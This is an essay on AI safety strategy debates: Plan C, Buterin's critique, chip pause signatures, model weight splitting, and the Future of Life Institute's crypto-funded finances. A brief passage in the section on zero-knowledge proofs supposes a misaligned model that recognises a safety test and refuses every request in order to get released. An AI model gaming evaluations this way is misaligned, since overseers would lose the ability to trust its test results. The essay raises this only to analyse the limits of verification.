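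Plan C is for a world where nobody achieves that and the race continues. It applies if the leading companies are "alignment-pilled", meaning roughly that they take the problem of misaligned AI seriously. They pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest less careful company lasts, and spend that time on alignment research. They wait to pause until their AIs are close to superintelligence, because those AIs could help with the research. Then they release "hopefully-aligned superintelligence" just before the rival overtakes them. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that world.

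He criticized SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which he defines as the view that careful companies, their employees and even whole countries are obliged to stop, whether or not their rivals do. He thinks AI safety people were right to put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT alerted the public to AI, but that they have now gone too far. He fears that some of them would give up Plan C for a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A, or for none.

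Mowshowitz agreed that a large part of humanity's chances may lie in worlds without a global pause, and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complained that Alexander had picked the weakest version to attack. Under his plan, a company could halt its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Irving does not think a promise to pause only if others do would be easier to get, because it commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan needs a similar judgment, but only when the company decides whether to restart.

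There may also be very little lead to use. The LessWrong contributor CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. Epoch AI's figures suggested a longer lead over OpenAI, but only in hacking. If OpenAI counts as one of the careful companies in Plan C, the gap between it and Anthropic is irrelevant, and the two need a joint lead over everyone else.

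### Buterin's objection

*Contra Scott on SURA*, which Buterin published on November 28, argues largely from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. In one of them, Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. The broader principle is a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because everybody believes they are the good guys and could use the plan to justify getting ahead.

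EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin expects that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might come to see the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat. Trying to stay ahead would reward secrecy and lead the leaders to trust fewer people. Buterin describes a shift among Bay Area AI intellectuals from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, the older ideal was to find terms that strangers and opponents could accept, and the newer one is to help a trusted few win and hope that they share the benefits. He also doubts that they would share, arguing that the laboratories' redistribution plans concentrate on their own countries and give nobody elsewhere an enforceable claim.

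*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thinks it should be open and cheap for everyone. He expects AI to match his own skills within a year, but keeps working on it because other companies would build it anyway. He is only one researcher, and he worries more about his career and inequality than about extinction. But he has reached the same conclusion as the Americans he distrusts, as Buterin's objection predicts.

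Neither of Buterin's two summaries of Plan C fully matches Alexander's definition. In the first, the good companies accelerate as fast as they can, build a dangerous AI well before everyone else, and then make it safe. This omits the pause among companies and the condition that a global pause has failed. The second, more careful summary restores the pause among companies, but it still begins with them racing to widen their lead today. Alexander's definition doesn't include that step, although he does say the plan benefits from the companies being as far ahead as possible. The second summary also ends with the release of an "aligned" AI, where Alexander wrote only "hopefully-aligned". *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) is less accurate, because it describes the leading company halting its rivals' work around the world, whereas Alexander's plan has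 the companies pause their own work.

The missing condition matters for the golden rule. If everyone followed the rule "pause if the others will, and otherwise try to stay ahead", and could see that the others were following it, everyone would pause, so the rule is a decent one. But a fallback that depends on a long lead requires companies to build that lead before anyone knows whether the pause has failed. Rivals would struggle to distinguish this preparation from racing, so it could make the pause less likely. Buterin's criticism therefore applies much more strongly to the preparations for Plan C than to the plan as Alexander wrote it.

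### Analogies for joining a race

Alexander replied within days, and Pace quotes part of the answer. Alexander favors win-win bargaining and accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange their pause. But he rejects the idea that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask them to drop out halfway through an election. He also wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he hates, because he doesn't want to leave it to bad people.

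On December 3, Pace offered three different analogies. In the first, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In the second, one country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and another races to do so first. In the third, a lethally addictive social network is spreading, and its opponents build an equally lethal competitor that they intend to fix once everybody has joined. For each, he asked whether one should reward the second group or condemn it along with the first.

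Pace has found a weakness in Alexander's list. A Ukrainian soldier or a Democratic candidate does not risk killing everyone by taking part, whereas an AI company that races might build the thing it fears. But two of Pace's examples put the reader in charge of a government that has already stopped the first group and can punish the second, while Plan C is for people who have no such power. The social network is a better test because nobody in that example can shut it down. The answer then depends on how likely the competitor is to fix its product in time, and on how many people it would kill who might otherwise have lived. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will answer differently, and analogies won't resolve their disagreement.

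Buterin and Alexander are closer on the practical question than their tone suggests. Both would prefer a mutual pause, and neither treats quitting as the only ethical course. EconoTimes reports that Buterin presents SURA as one option for people who think their work is too dangerous, and also suggests moving to purely socially beneficial work or quietly leaving the field.

### Racing and open weights are separate questions

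Many rationalists who share Buterin's dislike of racing disagree with him about open weights. He sympathizes with the laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their weights, and thinks it wrong to judge these laboratories all under one label. He thinks published weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. He finds it hard to take the insult "distillation attackers" seriously. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If these laboratories do catch up this way, however, their models may inherit some habits of the models they learned from, and Demski's worry about similar AIs would apply to them even more strongly.

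Open weights also make Plan C harder. The careful companies have only as much time as their lead over the nearest careless one, and publishing a model's weights gives every follower a better starting point. Supporters of the plan therefore have a reason to oppose publishing weights, at least for models near the frontier. Buterin would regard that as another argument against the plan.

Mowshowitz opposes Alexander's position on SURA about as firmly as Buterin does, but he is glad that the closed companies are ahead. When American agencies and technology companies urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant cryptography in December, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that AI would keep gaining abilities nobody had considered, and that some could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. Grace's view that too little regulation is far worse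 than too much also seems to favor caution about publishing weights, although her argument is about stopping dangerous AI in general.

Someone can consistently think that nobody should build a superintelligence and that, if a dangerous model exists, fewer people should have it. Buterin's 2023 idea of banning the most advanced research and requiring openness below that level might bring the two sides closer. It would work only if the ban started below the level at which a model becomes dangerous in the wrong hands, because a later treaty could not take back published copies.

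## Crypto's tools and money in AI safety

Enforcing a ban on the most advanced AI requires a way to stop the computers that would break it. Buterin thinks cryptography, the mathematics of secrets and proofs, could supply part of one. Cryptocurrency, which is built on cryptography, has also paid for a lot of AI safety work. People call both "crypto", but here they have little to do with each other. The tools don't depend on cryptocurrency wealth, and organizations that have no use for a blockchain have accepted the money.

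### A pause button for chips

In 2025 Buterin described the pause he would want if liability rules proved too weak. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, which would keep running only if the chip received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. These bodies could withhold their signatures to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent.

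Each body would use its own secret key to sign a short message authorizing AI hardware to run that week. The chip would store the three matching public keys, which can check signatures but can't produce them. If all three signatures are valid, the hardware runs for another week; otherwise it stops.

The message would not mention any particular device, so signatures that work for one machine would work for all. Buterin wants this because legal shutdowns tend to acquire exemptions, starting with the military. The three bodies could still cheat by sending their signatures only to a favored army. The chip could help prevent this by requiring proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, a public record stored on many computers. Everyone else could then copy them. Buterin treats this as optional. The blockchain would only make the signatures public, and people would still have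 to decide whether AI had become too dangerous to run.

Because the machines need all three signatures to keep running, any one body could halt them if it were worried, and a rogue AI would need all three keys to keep them running through a pause. The disadvantage is that the machines could also stop by accident. If each body had a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in a given week, for example because of a hack or a lost key, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be about 79 percent. If each body's weekly chance were 0.1 percent, the yearly chance would still be about 14 percent. A government that controlled one of the bodies could also threaten to stop everyone's hardware.

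The scheme also does not affect machines people already own. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new machine had the lock from today, unlocked machines would still provide an eighth of the total after three years. After five years, roughly the timeline Buterin had in mind, they would provide about 3 percent, which is within his target. But that assumes every manufacturer starts at once, and a few years of negotiation would use up most of the margin.

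Owners might try to remove the chip, so Buterin would add random inspections. He leaves out consumer devices, and hopes the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from adding them later. The signatures would also have to be unforgeable, which is uncertain after the attack on HAWK. Buterin admits that the plan has weaknesses, but it is more specific than most calls for a pause, and it would place little burden on developers until somebody used it.

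### Splitting a model and checking its work

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin considers how he would approach AI safety if he worried more about superintelligence and open weights but kept the ethics he admires in Alexander's older essays. Cryptography could help someone with those views because it can keep a model closed without giving one company control of it.

One method is to split the weights. Suppose the secret is the number 7. One holder gets a random number from 0 to 99, say 52, and the other gets 55. The two numbers add up to 107, and the last two digits, 07, are the secret. Neither holder can learn anything about the secret from one number alone. The same method works for every number in a model's weights. Other versions let any three of five holders rebuild the secret, so losing one share doesn't destroy the model.

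A thief would then have to break into several organizations, and no single holder could run the model secretly. To run it, the holders could combine their shares inside protected hardware, or compute the answer jointly without revealing their shares, which is much slower. But the company that trained the model once had a complete copy, and it would be very hard for the company to prove it had deleted that copy. The holders might also collude, and splitting up a misaligned model does not make it any less misaligned when they all agree to run it.

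A developer can also prove facts about a model without publishing it. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, which commits the developer to that exact model. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that a particular answer came from this model, or that the model passed an agreed set of tests. Such proofs have usually taken far more computing power than running the model.

Checks like these could help with Plan C, where rivals who agree to pause need to see that the others are pausing too. A company could use them to prove that a declared training run stayed under a limit, but not that it had no undeclared run in another building, so somebody would still have to track the chips.

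A proof that a developer followed a rule also does not show that its model's goals are good. Suppose a developer proves that its model refused all 10,000 test requests for help with a weapon. The proof doesn't show whether the model would refuse the next request, or why it refused these. A misaligned model that recognized the test could also refuse all 10,000 in order to be released, and the proof would be just as valid. The checks are therefore most useful for enforcing promises between people who distrust each other. Alignment researchers still have to work out which tests would reveal a bad goal.

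### Choosing what to fund

Crypto communities have also experimented with ways to allocate funding. Buterin thinks d/acc needs these methods because open vaccines or secure open-source software can benefit everyone without giving anyone a way to charge for them. He notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary, which makes them harder for the public to trust.

Buterin helped develop quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up small donations. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100, but if a hundred people give $1 each, it gets $10,000. The formula favors projects with many donors, and Buterin accepts the common criticism that it becomes a popularity contest, in which projects that users see get funded and the obscure code they depend on gets nothing.

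In his newer idea, deep funding, jurors make smaller judgments. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. So he would ask jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much, rather than what a project is worth to humanity. Each juror answers a few randomly chosen questions, competing AI models answer the rest, and the mechanism combines the models in whatever proportions best match the jurors' answers.

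This might work well for software, where programmers can see which code depends on which. It looks harder for alignment, where experts disagree about which research is useful. If the jury is confused, models that imitate it will repeat that confusion across many more projects. Crypto's largest known gift to AI safety came about through a much less careful process.

### The Shiba Inu gift

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that began more or less as a joke. Fortune (2021) reported that its anonymous creator gave Buterin more than half of all the tokens and that he put most of them permanently out of circulation. Buterin had not asked for the tokens, and CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports his explanation that the creators gave him the tokens to promote the coin.

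In May 2021 he gave away much of what was left. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, reported that he had sent an Indian relief fund over 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and other tokens, worth an estimated $1.2 billion. By mid-October the fund had collected only about $430 million from all its donors. A large sale of a meme coin drives its price down, so the price of one token is a poor guide to what a trillion will sell for.

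Buterin also gave tokens to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), expecting it to get $10 million to $25 million for them. By his account, it got roughly $500 million.

The tax records fit his account. FLI reported $665,882,523 in noncash gifts for 2021 and a loss of $123,558,439 on asset sales, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes charities' filings. The gifts minus the loss come to about $542 million. Buterin's $500 million is 75 percent of the gifts' reported value. The public figures don't separate his gift from any smaller ones, but FLI calls him its largest donor by far.

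FLI had been a small charity. It received $481,825 in contributions in 2020, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and about 1,400 times that in 2021. The EA Forum's page about FLI lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, long the main funder of effective altruist work on AI, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The noncash gifts FLI received in 2021 were worth 277 times those two sums combined.

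The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a $25 million grants program that year, equal to about 5 percent of what Buterin says the tokens brought in. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) also lists fellowships for AI researchers that the institute named after him.

### Where the rest went

FLI's accounts look very strange to anyone who reads only one year of them.

| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Spending, including grants ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
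|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) net assets fell by $525 million in 2022. FLI's *2023 financial statement* attributes $150.8 million of this to investment losses, which equaled 28 percent of what FLI had at the start of the year. Another $372.7 million went out as grants. The investment losses and the 2021 loss on sales together erased about 41 percent of the gifts' reported value before FLI could spend it.

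FLI gave much of the grant money to organizations it had set up itself. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a list of grants drawn from tax data, includes $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 for the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both to 2025, but the recipients' own filings put them in 2022. (The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.)

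Siviq, another site that publishes tax returns, shows the Lightcone Foundation ending 2022 with $147.7 million, about 88 percent of it in publicly traded securities and nearly all the rest in hedge funds and closely held companies. The money from the meme coin was by then in an ordinary investment portfolio. The foundation's four directors, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Mihaela Chita-Tegmark, also sat on FLI's board.

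The two new foundations account for $187.6 million, about half of the grants FLI made in 2022. The other $185.1 million doesn't appear in Kindora's list, so the easily accessible records cover only half of the largest outflow. Such lists are often incomplete, so the gap is not evidence of anything improper.

Some of the money has since come back. The Future of Life Institute's independently audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45,197,838 in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, more than 99 percent of FLI's revenue. FLI's balance of $4.3 million therefore understates its resources, because a sister organization holds a large endowment that supports its spending.

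The Future of Life Institute (FLI) discloses this in outline on its current *Finances* page, which describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and partly an endowment, and links to FLI's latest tax return. An earlier version of the page listed $85,000 in income from individual and new donors for 2024, against $17 million in spending. Finding out who controls the endowment still requires looking up the Lightcone Foundation's filings.

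### The break in March 2026

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI. He said his donation did not mean he agreed with its current political stance on AI, CryptoPotato reported. He feared that big political campaigns for AI safety could end in authoritarianism or a global backlash, as governments and corporations fought over control of the technology. He also objected to relying on safeguards he considers fragile, a description that would fit refusals trained into an open-weights model.

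Aguirre, who leads FLI, replied by naming goals they still share, including secure chips and formal verification. Siviq's copy of FLI's 2024 tax return supports this. It lists Mithril Security as FLI's best-paid contractor, with $1,452,708 for research on securing computing hardware, more than five times the $277,827 that FLI reported in lobbying fees. Buterin had also recommended formal verification and hardware security in 2025, as work that protects both Ethereum and everyone else.

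FLI's spending on media and outreach grew from about $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025. Its total spending grew almost as fast, so their share of the total rose only from 11 percent to between 12 and 13 percent. However, more than half of FLI's 2025 spending went to grants, and some recipients may run their own campaigns.

Buterin's position is also a little awkward, because his hardware pause needs political support. Three international bodies could stop the world's AI chips only if many governments gave them that power, and governments are unlikely to do so without public pressure. He could answer that campaigning for a rule that binds everyone equally, including armies, is safer than campaigning to give a government or company special powers. That distinction is reasonable, but campaigners don't control what legislators write. FLI could make the same point about its own campaigns.

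### Did the money buy agreement?

FLI took an enormous gift from Buterin and then pursued politics that he rejects, while he kept criticizing much of the field he had helped to fund. FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and their public disagreement makes that easy to believe. Their case therefore lends little support to the common suspicion that donors determine what a field believes.

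Buterin had no more leverage than any other critic, probably largely because he gave everything at once and without conditions. A donor who gives $5 million a year can threaten to stop, so the recipient has a reason to keep him happy. Tallinn, who has also donated to FLI, takes part in its decisions, but as one of five directors.

Buterin's money still affected the debate by letting FLI's directors promote their own views on a far larger scale. The gift was somewhat at odds with his distrust of plans to empower small groups, because it gave a handful of people hundreds of millions of dollars to spend as they thought best, though he had expected the sum to be a small fraction of that.

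Other crypto donors have set more conditions. In *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced an anonymous gift of 3,001 MKR, a token that gives its holders votes in a lending project on Ethereum. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor limited MIRI's spending of the money to $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million in 2025. The same donor had given MIRI $1.01 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, in 2017.

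MIRI announced support from Buterin at the same time, and its leader, Soares, later argued that no defense will hold against a superintelligence. So Buterin has funded at least two organizations whose leaders reject important parts of his program.

Crypto wealth has been riskier for recipients when they depended on a donor staying rich. The FTX Future Fund, which supported many effective altruist projects in 2022, ended that November when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. FLI also lost heavily in the markets that year, but it already had its money, and by the end of December it held only $28,400 in digital assets.
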